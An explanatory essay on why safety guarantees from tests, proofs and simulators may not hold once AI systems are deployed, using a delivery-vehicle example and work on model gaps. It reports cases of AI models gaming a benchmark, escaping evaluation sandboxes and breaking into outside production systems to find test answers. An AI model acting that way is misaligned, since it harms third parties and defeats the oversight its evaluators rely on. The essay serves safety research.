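# Why safety guarantees from controlled environments may fail in unforeseen deployment environments

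## The argument and where it comes from

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) try to establish that a system is safe before they release it. They run it in a laboratory or simulator, score it on test questions, or prove mathematically that its design obeys some rule. These methods all examine the system under chosen conditions, but much of the harm people worry about would occur outside those conditions. Years before the present generation of AI systems, some people argued that nobody can close this gap, and so nobody can guarantee the safety of a system general enough to cope with an open world.

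An *agent* is anything that takes in information and acts on it. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang writes an agent as a triple ⟨P, S, A⟩, where P is the sequence of percepts it receives over a period, S the sequence of internal states it passes through, and A the sequence of actions it takes. A thermostat is an agent by this broad definition, and so is a program that reads email and books flights. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that affects its percepts or that its actions can change.

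A *controlled environment* is a laboratory, simulator, test set or formal model whose conditions the designers set. The *deployment environment* is the real-world setting where people use the system, including conditions nobody listed. A warehouse robot might be tested on a marked floor with a dozen boxes of known weight, then deployed in a working warehouse with a wet patch by the loading door, a visitor's child, and whatever shelving the owner buys next year.

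Between the two stands the *environment model*, the designers' description of the deployment environment, which they may write out in full or merely imply by the tests they pick. A *safety guarantee* is a claim that a system meets a stated safety requirement whenever stated assumptions hold, and the environment model supplies many of those assumptions. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call the difference between the environment model and the real world the *model gap*. One of their examples concerns a key-value store, a simple database that files each value under a name. An AI agent with orders to make one faster raised its throughput about sixfold and passed every correctness test. It had stopped storing the values: the benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated them when asked. Real users store arbitrary values. (The written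 requirements had also forgotten to mention that a store must store things, which is a separate fault.)

### The premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Designers cannot fully describe the environments that an agent will face.
2. Nobody can foresee the environments of the future.
3. An agent has only so much time, energy and input, so it cannot behave optimally.

Therefore, safety that designers have shown under control may not hold in use.

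The premise about description is that the world as it already is contains too much to describe, and that designers do not know in advance which parts matter. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proving software resists attack requires a list of the ways an attacker might disturb it, while proving that it threatens nothing else would require first knowing, and writing into the proof, all the ways its actions might damage the rest of the world.

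Designers can misjudge even an environment they built themselves. Krentsel and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test in a sandbox that its evaluators believed was sealed. The model exploited an unknown flaw in the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. The evaluators' environment model included the false assumption that the sandbox had no way out.

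Predicting future conditions is another problem, because even a perfect description of today's world would go out of date. A program that runs correctly on a graphics processor may crash after a driver update leaves it less memory. Deploying a system can also change the conditions it runs in, because people alter their habits around it.

Limits on time, energy and input would remain even if the other two problems were solved, because they concern the agent rather than its designers' knowledge of the world. An agent with a complete description of its surroundings that never went out of date may still lack the time to work out what to do before it has to act.

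### A system that learns after it leaves the laboratory

*Safe Baby AGI*, a four-page paper by Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015), is the most compact statement of the argument. It responds to proposals to slow or stop research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can take on a very wide range of tasks, until theorists could guarantee its safety. Bieger and his colleagues argued that this guarantee would never come.

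The argument starts from the word "general". A system is general only if it can handle environments that its designers did not foresee. To do that it must adapt, which means acquiring knowledge after it is switched on. Its behaviour then depends on its experience as well as its design. Two copies of the same program with different histories may respond differently to the same new situation, so a reader of the source code could not tell which response to expect without knowing those histories.

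Bieger and colleagues add that computation uses energy, hardware and time, and that intelligent computation also needs relevant knowledge. Even a system with the right data may never reach the right conclusion, because at any moment it could draw infinitely many inferences and has time for only a few. A very powerful AI would therefore still make mistakes. Nobody can predict how a fallible, adaptive system will behave over the middle to long term in a complex and unknown environment, even with its blueprint. They conclude that "hard theoretical guarantees" are impossible for such systems.

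The paper makes much more confident claims about the early stage of such a system. It predicts that a "baby" AGI could not yet charm its keepers or hide its abilities, because it would lack the knowledge and resources, and it bases its proposed remedy, a supervised upbringing, on this. But the prediction concerns a learning system that does not exist yet, and it relies on what the system lacks rather than on a forecast of each situation it will meet. If limits can support such a claim about a young system, the argument needs a further reason why they never could for an older one. The paper does offer a reason of a kind, that knowledge and resources grow, but keepers might also restrict that growth.

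### Insufficient knowledge and resources

Behind the paper stands an idea that Wang has defended since his dissertation, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System* (1995). He defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while it works with insufficient knowledge and resources. "Insufficient" has an exact sense here. A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it can afford to run that procedure. The Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources is that an intelligent system normally has neither. Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, break it into three parts:

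- *Finite.* The system works with a constant processing capacity, in speed and in storage.
- *Real-time.* Problems can turn up at any moment, and a solution may lose value as time passes.
- *Open.* The system accepts data and problems of any content, provided that they arrive in a format it can read.

Each part is stricter than it looks. Every computer is finite, but most do not manage their own limits. When a disk is full, as Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* points out, the user decides what to delete. An ordinary algorithm that needs three seconds returns nothing after two and nothing extra if the user waits four seconds more, so it does not work in real time in Wang's sense. An open system cannot turn away a task because it is too hard, or a report because it contradicts what the system believes. This requirement separates Wang's idea from the economist Herbert Simon's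 older notion of bounded rationality. A system with limited resources can still have enough of them if it accepts only the tasks it can handle, but an open system cannot restrict its tasks in this way.

Wang uses this assumption to argue that no solution can be absolutely correct or optimal. When nothing restricts what a system may encounter, later observations can contradict any of its predictions, however good its record so far. A system short of time also has to skip possibilities it knows are relevant, and one of those might have led to a better answer. The system should still learn from its past, since some strategies work better than others, but learning helps only when the future resembles the past in the respects that matter. Otherwise, adapting to past experience can make its results worse.

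Wang includes these limits in the definition of intelligence, rather than treating them as an unfortunate fact about computers, because they distinguish intelligence from ordinary computation. A sorting program sorts perfectly, but nobody calls it intelligent. It has a complete procedure and the time to run it, so computation is enough. A system needs intelligence when it lacks such a procedure or the time to run it.

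Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, rejected the addition of resource limits as "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if somebody invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Wang replied that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system need not converge on an unlimited one as it gains resources. Peter Stone, another computer scientist, called the case for Wang's definition thoughtful but titled his commentary *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020).

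The dispute matters for safety because the definition makes the argument's premises very hard to deny. An open system can meet environments nobody foresaw, and finite capacity and real-time pressure limit what it can do there. The designers' ignorance more or less follows too, because if they could describe the environment completely, they could load as much of the description as memory allowed into the system, and its knowledge would no longer be insufficient. Wang drew the consequence himself in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a non-profit institute for AGI safety. He held that under the assumption no AI can be guaranteed safe, but that people should still make systems as safe as they can.

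But this necessity comes from Wang's definition of intelligence, so it holds only for systems that meet the definition. A controller that never changes after it leaves the factory does not, even if its maker calls it intelligent. Wang acknowledges this limit, writing that discussions of AI safety must separate systems whose behaviour is settled entirely during design from systems that get most of their knowledge, including moral knowledge, from their own experience. Many current products fit neither group neatly, because their networks stay fixed after training but must still handle a stream of new documents, tools and instructions.

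### A strong and a weak conclusion

The claim that safety guarantees may not hold in use can mean two things. The strong reading is that no guarantee about an agent's behaviour in deployment is possible. The weak reading is that guarantees are possible, but each depends on assumptions that deployment may break.

Few people dispute the weak conclusion, and those who want to prove AI systems safe mostly accept it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guarantee relative to a model of the world and adds that the model need not be complete. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grants that no proof brings certainty, because the written requirement may leave something out and the proof may contain an error. The institute still wanted proofs because they add confidence. *Mathematics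 for Safe AI*, which Dalrymple wrote in 2023 for ARIA, a British research funding agency, takes a bolder position. It predicts models that "comprehensively capture" the physical phenomena and social conditions on which human flourishing depends, which comes close to denying outright the premise about description.

The strong conclusion does not follow from the premises. Let W be the set of situations that deployment can present, and M the set that the environment model admits. A sound proof can establish that the agent is safe in every member of M. Users want safety in every member of W, and they get it if W lies wholly inside M. The premises about description and foresight imply that nobody can list W, but they do not imply that W has members outside M, because one set can contain another that nobody has listed. For example, anyone can prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even without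 writing down all the pairs.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) applies the same idea to a learning agent. The agent's safety properties hold in every probabilistic environment that the formal model can express, so the designers do not need to foresee which one the agent will meet. However, the proof assumes that its computing core lies outside the part of the world that changes. A real core is hardware and can lose power, so the proposed remedies include a back-up power supply.

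The premise about limits also does not establish the strong conclusion. A chess program with one second per move will play badly, but it can still be certain never to make an illegal move. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes regret, which measures how far an agent's performance falls short of an optimal policy with full information, from whether the agent will stay inside a safety envelope, a set of acceptable states, *whatever* policy it generates. The same distinction applies to the unpredictability that Bieger and colleagues stress. Behavior can be unpredictable and still bounded, like the path of a tethered goat, as long as the rope holds.

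So the strong conclusion needs an extra premise, such as "no one can guarantee safety in an environment without describing it" or "only optimal behaviour is safe". Neither is obvious. A defender could instead adopt Krentsel and colleagues' more careful claim that, in an open, changing world, nobody can generally *certify* that the model gap is closed. Reasoning inside M cannot reveal what M leaves out, and a larger M has the same problem. They allow exceptions for bounded cases. Designers can certify a circuit's addition of two 8-bit numbers for all 65,536 possible input pairs, though not the chip's behaviour when it overheats.

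Under this repaired claim, a deployed system may still be perfectly safe, but nobody can prove that it is without assuming something about the world. How damaging this is depends on the assumption. People can inspect and test a rope to check the assumption that it will hold, but they can't check in this way the assumption that nothing will happen that they failed to imagine.

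## What a safety guarantee states

Suppose engineers prove that a small delivery vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) will stop within 20 metres if road friction is at least 0.3. Friction here means a number μ, the largest braking force the road can supply divided by the vehicle's weight. Dry asphalt might give 0.7 and ice 0.1. The vehicle can slow down by at most μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². Braking at that rate from speed v, it stops after a distance

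d = v² / (2μg).

At a friction coefficient of 0.3, the vehicle stops in 17 metres, which leaves 3 metres to spare if there is an obstacle 20 metres ahead. On ice it needs 51 metres to stop, so it would hit the same obstacle at nearly 8 m/s.

The engineers correctly proved an if-then statement, but its "if" part is false on ice. The statement is still true there, but it gives no information about where the vehicle will stop. The vehicle can still stop in time when the assumption fails. At a friction of 0.26, for example, it needs 19.6 metres.

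### The conditional form

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write this structure as a formula for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines in which software controls physical equipment. An *abstract guarantee* Ĝ is a property of a model m, together with any material x, such as training data, that designers used with it. An *operational guarantee* G is a property of a real system w in a real environment e. An assumption A connects them:

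(m, x) satisfies Ĝ, and (w, e, m, x) satisfies A ⇒ (w, e) satisfies G.

For the vehicle, m is the braking formula, Ĝ is stopping within 20 metres according to that formula, and G is a real vehicle stopping on a real road. Mathematics can establish Ĝ, but checking whether A holds requires observing the road.

Li and colleagues require assumptions to be falsifiable, and they exclude from their survey vague ones such as "the environment behaves reasonably." A developer could use an assumption like that to defend any guarantee after a failure. If a vehicle crashed on ice, for example, its maker could claim that the guarantee still held because an icy road is not a reasonable environment.

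The engineers' statement leaves out some of the vehicle's assumptions. The formula assumes a level road and brakes that reach full force at once. If the brakes took effect half a second late, the vehicle would travel 5 metres further. It would then need 22 metres to stop at a friction of 0.3 and would hit the obstacle, even on a road that meets the stated condition. The obstacle must also be detected while it is still 20 metres away.

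Published guarantees often leave out conditions like these. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. When they sorted the assumptions by subject, about 54% of the labels concerned the model and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. They judged that many papers relied on good sensors without saying so, although a count of written assumptions cannot show how many.

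Engineers can avoid assumptions about the road by promising less. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) places requirements in the environment rather than in the machine. "The vehicle does not hit anything" is such a requirement. He reserves the word *specification* for a narrower statement that a programmer can implement without knowing anything more about the environment, such as "apply full braking within a tenth of a second of an obstacle signal". Engineers can prove that the software meets this specification without mentioning roads, although the proof still assumes a working computer. To conclude that the vehicle will not hit anything, they need the assumption about friction again.

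### Four kinds of guarantee

Developers also offer guarantees that are not proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a formal model merely makes these beliefs explicit. The beliefs depend on the kind of guarantee, as the vehicle example shows.

| Kind of guarantee | What engineers might claim | What must hold in deployment |
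|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | From 10 m/s, the vehicle stops within 20 m on any road with friction of at least 0.3. | The environment model is correct about the road, the brakes and the computer. |
| Statistical bound | In 3,000 stops picked at random from normal use, the vehicle never needed more than 20 m. With 95% confidence, it does so in fewer than 1 stop in 1,000. | Future stops come from the same probability distribution as the sample. |
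| Asymptotic learning theorem | As the vehicle makes more stops, its estimate of the friction converges on the true value. | The road belongs to the class of environments that the theorem covers, such as roads with constant friction. |
| Record of passed tests | The vehicle stopped in time in all 40 trials on a test track. | Future conditions resemble the trials in every respect that affects braking. |

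A formal proof covers every case that the environment model admits, including those nobody would have time to test. AI agents wrote a file-compression program called lean-zip in Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs. They proved that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. (Lean (2026) presented the theorem with a different condition, an output limit that the caller sets.) kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes trying to break the program by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs. More than 105 million runs found no memory vulnerabilities in the verified code.

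They did find two faults outside the verified code. The unverified part of lean-zip that reads archive headers used the file size given in the header without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on, and could make a program write past the end of a block of memory. The proof had assumed that the runtime was correct.

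The environment model has to cover the computer as well as the world around it. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) lists nine assumptions behind its security argument in a table. One is that the hardware works correctly. According to another entry, the deployed system includes unverified start-up code and device drivers.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that current verifiers prove properties of an ideal neural network that calculates with exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds its results. Rounding makes the order of operations matter. In a common number format, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Hardware that does many additions in parallel may change their order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that is right about the ideal network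 can still be wrong about the deployed one.

A statistical bound does not give certainty, but it requires engineers to know much less about how the environment works. They can sample stops instead of modelling friction and brakes. If the vehicle needed more than 20 metres once in 1,000 stops on average, it would have only a 5% chance of making 3,000 stops without exceeding that distance, which is where the table's 95% comes from. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a looser example. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. This "probably" is fairly weak, since a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure.

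More miles would tighten the estimate, but they would not help if deployment differs from the test. The paper notes that human drivers might start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. The old miles would then no longer represent the conditions the cars face. Li and colleagues find that safety monitors based on conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to put margins around new predictions, also rely on deployment matching the test, an assumption called "no distribution shift".

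Designers can also turn a proof into a statistical bound by estimating how likely the environment model is to be wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* supposes that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the designers have proved a system safe in the model for n steps, it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps and an ε of one in 10,000, that is about 90%. Unlike the proof alone, this bound accounts for possible errors in the model, but it is only as reliable as the estimate of ε, which has to come from experience with the model.

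An asymptotic learning theorem typically states that, given enough data or computing time, a learner comes as close as desired to a standard in every environment of some class. Suppose that the vehicle measures friction at every stop and averages the measurements. If the friction is constant and the measurement errors cancel out, the average converges on the true value. If instead nine stops in ten are on asphalt at 0.7 and the tenth is on ice at 0.1, the average settles at 0.64. The vehicle then predicts a stopping distance of 8 metres, but on ice it needs 51. The theorem does not cover this road because the friction varies. Even on a road it does cover, the theorem does not limit the number of crashes in the first month unless it also gives a rate of convergence.

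A record of passed tests alone has the weakest connection to future behaviour, because nobody picked the forty trials at random from real use and no theorem links them to the forty-first stop. But tests have one advantage over proofs in that they run the real system. Fuzzing lean-zip exercised the runtime along with the verified code, which exposed a fault in something the proof assumed was correct. Similarly, braking trials on a real road would reveal a half-second delay in the brakes even if the engineers had not thought to model one.

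### Three gaps

A guarantee can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the environment. Krentsel and colleagues use six letters to keep the possibilities apart:

- P is the implementation, the code and configuration under assessment.
- R is the requirements, the written constraints on acceptable behaviour.
- M is the environment model.
- E is the evaluator, the procedure that accepts or rejects P, such as a test suite, a code review or a proof checker.
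- W is the real world in which people deploy P.
- I is the intent, what the people responsible want the deployed system to do.

Developers revise P until E(P, R, M) = pass. A pass supports the claim that P satisfies R under M, but the people responsible want P to satisfy I in W. The *model gap* is the difference between M and W, and the *requirement gap* is the difference between R and I. There is an *evaluation gap* if E accepts P even though P violates R in a situation that M allows.

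The delivery vehicle could have all three. Suppose R is "stop within 20 metres", M contains every road with friction of at least 0.3, and E is a set of trials at friction 0.5 and above. A software fault weakens the brakes when friction is below 0.4, and the trials miss it. The engineers replace the trials with a proof, find the fault and correct it, which closes the evaluation gap. The vehicle still slides into obstacles on ice, because M leaves out the ice that W contains.

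The engineers then add ice to M. The proof no longer works at 10 m/s, so they limit the vehicle to 6 m/s, from which it can stop in 18 metres at a friction coefficient of 0.1. M now matches W on friction. But when the vehicle brakes with full force on dry asphalt, it spills a customer's soup, because R did not include protecting the cargo. If the engineers had instead started with this requirement gap and added a limit on deceleration to R, they would have prevented the spill, but the vehicle would still have hit obstacles on ice.

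Krentsel and colleagues point out that more realistic test values for the key-value store would also have narrowed its model gap, but would not have added the missing instruction to store things. People often discover such omissions only when they see the result. For example, someone may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an AI agent has paid out a four-figure refund.

Krentsel and colleagues hold that nobody can generally certify that the model gap or the requirement gap is closed, but they regard the evaluation gap as closable in principle. Closing it with a proof requires a sound proof checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let a very short bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

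An open gap does not always lead to harm. Krentsel and colleagues define a *false acceptance* as a case where E passes an implementation that would violate I under some relevant condition in W. That condition may never arise. For example, a vehicle that cannot cope with ice may get through several mild winters without an accident. Harm can also occur without a false acceptance. E may be right on the day of the test, but the vehicle may crash the following year after the council resurfaces the road with something slippery.

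### When the outer gaps can close

The requirement gap and the model gap can both close in a small enough case, such as Krentsel and colleagues' circuit for adding 8-bit numbers. The circuit takes two whole numbers x and y between 0 and 255 and outputs (x + y) mod 256, which means that the count starts again from zero after 255, so 200 plus 100 gives 44. If this is all anybody wants from the circuit, R states I exactly. M consists of every possible pair of inputs and the fixed rules of Boolean logic. Nothing outside M can affect the claim, because the claim is only about the circuit's logic.

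The example works because it keeps I and W small enough to write down. The intent is a single exact property, the inputs are finite in number, and the rules never change. This also makes the guarantee less useful to a buyer, who will also want the chip to answer quickly and use little power. Adding each of these requirements extends R and M and may create new gaps.

Other tasks have only some of these features. When a computer checks a mathematical proof, nothing outside the formal rules affects whether the proof is valid, so there is effectively no model gap. A requirement gap can remain, because a mathematician may have translated an informal conjecture into the wrong formal statement. When programmers speed up an existing program, its current behaviour shows much of what people want, which narrows the requirement gap. But the old program may have faults, and people cannot tell from its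 source code alone what conditions the new version will meet.

The delivery vehicle has neither advantage. Its owners could come closer to having them by running it only in a heated warehouse and measuring the floor's friction every morning, but it could not make deliveries there.

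## Whether an environment can be described completely

The delivery vehicle's engineers have to decide which conditions outside the warehouse to write down. They start with friction, the slope of the road and the delay in the brakes, then add flat tyres and the possibility that a parcel slips and covers the sensor. The premise about description is that this list never ends, or at least that nobody could know it was complete.

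### The qualification problem

The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), described this difficulty for programs that hold common-sense knowledge as sentences of logic and deduce from them what to do. For example, the rule that people can cross a river in a rowboat fails if the oars are missing, so the programmer adds that the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and must fit each other. The programmer can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of one that is missing. McCarthy called this the *qualification problem*.

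He also imagined putting an old puzzle to an annoying solver. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The solver proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. If the questioner excludes bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter. The solver objects to the intended solution because the boat might leak, and later because a sea monster might swallow it.

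People sometimes confuse this with the *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged. If a robot opens a door, everyone knows that the light stays on, but this does not follow in ordinary logic unless somebody writes it down. With 100 actions and 100 conditions, most of them unrelated, that takes nearly 10,000 extra statements. Logicians later found shorter ways. One is to write a single rule for each condition, so that 100 rules replace the nearly 10,000 statements. For example, the light is on after an action if the action switched it on, or if it was on before and the action did not switch it off.

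This repair works because the designers have already listed the actions and conditions, and only need a compact way to write down what they know. It doesn't solve the qualification problem, which concerns conditions missing from the list, because rules about the listed conditions can't supply the missing ones. Missing conditions are also harder to notice. Engineers who forget to state that braking leaves the road's friction unchanged will find out when their proof doesn't go through. But if they forget ice, they can still complete the proof, and the vehicle may then slide on an icy road.

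McCarthy's remedy, which he called circumscription, is to assume that the known obstacles are the only ones. Write A(P) for everything the program knows about a property P. Circumscription adds the following rule, for any property Φ that the program can define:

if A(Φ) holds and every Φ is a P, then every P is a Φ.

Circumscription assumes that no more things have a property than the facts require. Given that A, B and C are blocks, a program using this rule concludes that there are no other blocks. If the program then learns that D is a block, it has to withdraw that conclusion. In ordinary deduction, whatever follows from some facts still follows when more facts arrive, so McCarthy called circumscription a rule of conjecture. Puzzle-solvers can rely on it by convention, but anyone who met these six people at a real river should treat its result as a hypothesis.

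Engineers make the same conjecture when they conclude from a proof about braking that their vehicle will not hit anything. They assume that nothing outside their list will stop the brakes from working. A new fact about the road can overturn that assumption even though the proof remains valid.

McCarthy argued that probabilities do not solve this problem, because people form the normal picture of a situation before they consider odd possibilities, such as a sea monster, and so they usually have not assigned the odd ones a probability. For example, an engineer who has never thought of a covered sensor has not estimated how unlikely it is. This objection applies to probabilities that people assign by reasoning through a list. It has less force against a failure rate measured in normal use, which includes covered sensors whether or not anybody thought of them.

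Other researchers have tried to reason about actions without a complete description of the environment. *Tackling Qualification Problem* (2000) presents a logic that allows for exceptional conditions without listing them all among an action's requirements. In *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX*, Martin and Thielscher describe a system that plans as if actions will succeed as they normally do, and reasons about those assumptions when an action fails. This suits a robot that finds a door jammed, because it can try another door, but not a vehicle that discovers ice only by failing to stop and hitting something.

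### Whether a model fits the world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the moon, which had risen. The officers assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York. When people first recognised the problem, they tried to override it but failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

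Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the station's software correct would not have prevented the alarm. To prove a program correct, people write a specification of what it should do and show that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. Both the program and the specification are based on the designers' model of the world, so if that model has no moon in it, the two can agree perfectly and the alarm will still go off. Smith thought it somewhere between misleading and immoral to call this correctness, and wanted computer scientists to call it "relative consistency" instead.

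He pictured a row of three boxes, with the program on the left, the world on the right and the model between them. Logicians had a precise theory of how a program or description relates to a model, but nobody had a theory of how a model relates to the world. Simulation does not provide one, because programmers build the simulator from the model. A simulator for Thule would have left out the moon, as the model did, however many nights it simulated.

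Smith argued that even careful designers must leave things out of a model to make it usable, but the actions based on it take place in the whole world. For example, designers of automatic traffic lights modelled vehicles as pieces of metal big enough to trigger a detector under the road, so cyclists were left waiting at red because their bicycles didn't trigger it. He expected modelling to work better for warehouse inventories and flight paths, which have fairly clear objects and relationships, than for anything that depends on what people mean or intend.

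Designers could respond to Thule by adding the moon to the model, but Krentsel and colleagues argue that this starts a regress, because reasoning within a model M cannot reveal what M leaves out. Designers can write a richer model, M′, and show that M leaves out nothing important that M′ contains, but then they have to ask what M′ leaves out. They could instead test the system in the real world, but there are too many relevant conditions to try them all, some are too expensive or dangerous to try, and others have not arisen yet.

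The regress is sound, but it rules out only a *proof* that a model fits the world, and there can still be strong evidence that it does. The regress also applies to the claim that a bridge will stand, and people have good reasons to cross bridges. To find out whether careful people tend to leave out things that matter, we have to look at their record.

### What careful people have left out

Distributed systems spread one task over several computers. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three that their developers had proved correct: IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. None was in the protocols that the developers had verified. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the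 disk, because that code did not behave as the proofs assumed. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools.

Of the three gaps, the one in the environment model caused most of these bugs. The proofs kept bugs out of the parts they covered, which is some support for verification. The broken assumptions lay mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code, so designers have some idea where to look. A testing tool built for the study to target that boundary could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

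The flaw in WPA2, the protocol that then protected most Wi-Fi networks, was harder to find. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a secret key. A proof published in 2005 showed that this handshake keeps the key secret and that both sides know whom they are talking to. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that an attacker could make a device install the same key again. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat under one key, which made the encryption much weaker. The attack did not contradict the proof, because the key stayed secret. The formal model did not specify when a device should install the key, so it could not represent a device installing it twice. Specialists examined the handshake for more than a decade without finding the flaw, even though its objects and rules were very clearly defined.

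Models of physical machines can also be incomplete, because engineers leave out parts that seem too fast or too small to matter. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings as it runs so that a machine responds as desired. By 1980 theorists had proved that several such controllers were stable, which means roughly that their errors do not grow without limit. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein tested what happens when the model omits part of the machine, in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). In their main example, the designers' model was 2/(s + 1), which is control engineers' notation for a machine that responds with a lag of about one second. The simulated machine also had a part that settles in a fraction of a second, written 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

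A simpler controller shows why the fast part matters. Suppose that it measures the machine's output, multiplies it by a fixed number k, called the gain, and pushes back by that amount. According to the designers' model, this is stable for every positive k. With the fast part included, the system's behaviour depends on the equation

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0,

and a standard test shows that it is stable only if 229 + 458k is less than 31 × 259, so k must stay below about 17. An engineer who set the gain to 2 and left it there would never discover that the model was incomplete. The adaptive controllers changed their own gains, and their stability proofs put no ceiling on them. Rohrs and his colleagues found that a command oscillating at certain frequencies, or a persistent small disturbance, could drive the gain up until the system became unstable. They concluded that engineers could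 not use these algorithms with confidence on real machines. Control theorists later modified the algorithms, for instance by limiting how far the gains can drift.

The incomplete model was therefore dangerous only when the controller learned, because learning took the system into the region where the model was wrong. The AI agent that stopped storing values in its key-value store also found where its test differed from real use, though it did so by searching for a higher score.

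These cases can't be used to estimate how often models fail, because people write papers about the failures. However, Krentsel and colleagues report a count from a review of AI evaluations. In three of 141,006 runs, Anthropic's Claude models reached the live systems of outside organisations from tests that were supposed to be isolated.

### Describing too much instead of everything

The best objection to the premise is that a description need not be complete if it errs on the safe side. A *conservative over-approximation* is an environment model that allows everything the real environment can do, and probably much that it cannot. If the vehicle is safe under everything the model allows, it is safe on the road, and the designers do not have to work out which of those possibilities are real.

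The engineers can therefore assume only that friction is at least 0.1, instead of listing ice, oil, wet leaves and spilled soup. Each of these affects braking through friction. A lower limit on friction covers them all, along with slippery substances that nobody has thought of, so the guarantee would hold even if McCarthy's list were infinite.

The price is speed. Stopping within a distance d requires

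v ≤ √(2μgd).

With d = 20 metres and μ = 0.1, the limit is √39.24, or about 6.3 m/s. At a friction of 0.3 it was 10.8 m/s, which is why the original guarantee could allow 10. A three-kilometre delivery that took five minutes at 10 m/s now takes eight. The lower limit also applies on dry days, when a friction of 0.7 would let the vehicle stop within 20 metres from 16.6 m/s. If wet ice can bring friction down to 0.05, the limit drops to 4.4 m/s. If the model allows any friction, including zero, the limit is zero.

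The guarantee also assumes a level road, and more caution about friction does not fix this. On a downhill slope of 1 in 10, with friction at 0.1, gravity exactly cancels the braking force and the vehicle does not stop. Over-approximation protects the engineers from unlisted causes that act through a quantity they listed, such as friction, but not from a quantity they left out, such as slope.

The engineers could fix this by replacing the friction assumption with a broader one, that the vehicle slows by at least 0.98 m/s every second from the moment it detects the obstacle. This covers slopes, worn brakes and ice, and it follows by arithmetic that a vehicle travelling at 6.2 m/s stops within 20 metres on any road. But the engineers would then have to show that the vehicle slows that quickly everywhere, which again requires listing the things that might prevent it. McCarthy noticed that a rule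 broadened far enough conveys no information. His example is the rule that people can use a boat unless something prevents it, which, read literally, means only that they can use the boat unless they can't, and so is always true.

Conservatism works best when everything that matters acts through a few quantities that people can bound and measure. In *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, Pinto (2023) considers traditional control systems an example. Their designers limit the environment to an envelope of physical variables, and people can give the system only a fixed set of commands. When engineers leave it to the machine to understand a situation and choose goals, both the environment and the goals become hard to bound at design time. He adds that reducing uncertainty makes a design more complex and ultimately more expensive.

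### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan to extend this method to AI is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and fifteen others. The plan requires an environment model (which the paper calls a world model), a mathematical statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. The environment model should include every safety-relevant future effect of the AI system and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. The paper ranks environment models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The right-hand column below applies each level to the delivery vehicle.

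| Level | Environment model | For the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
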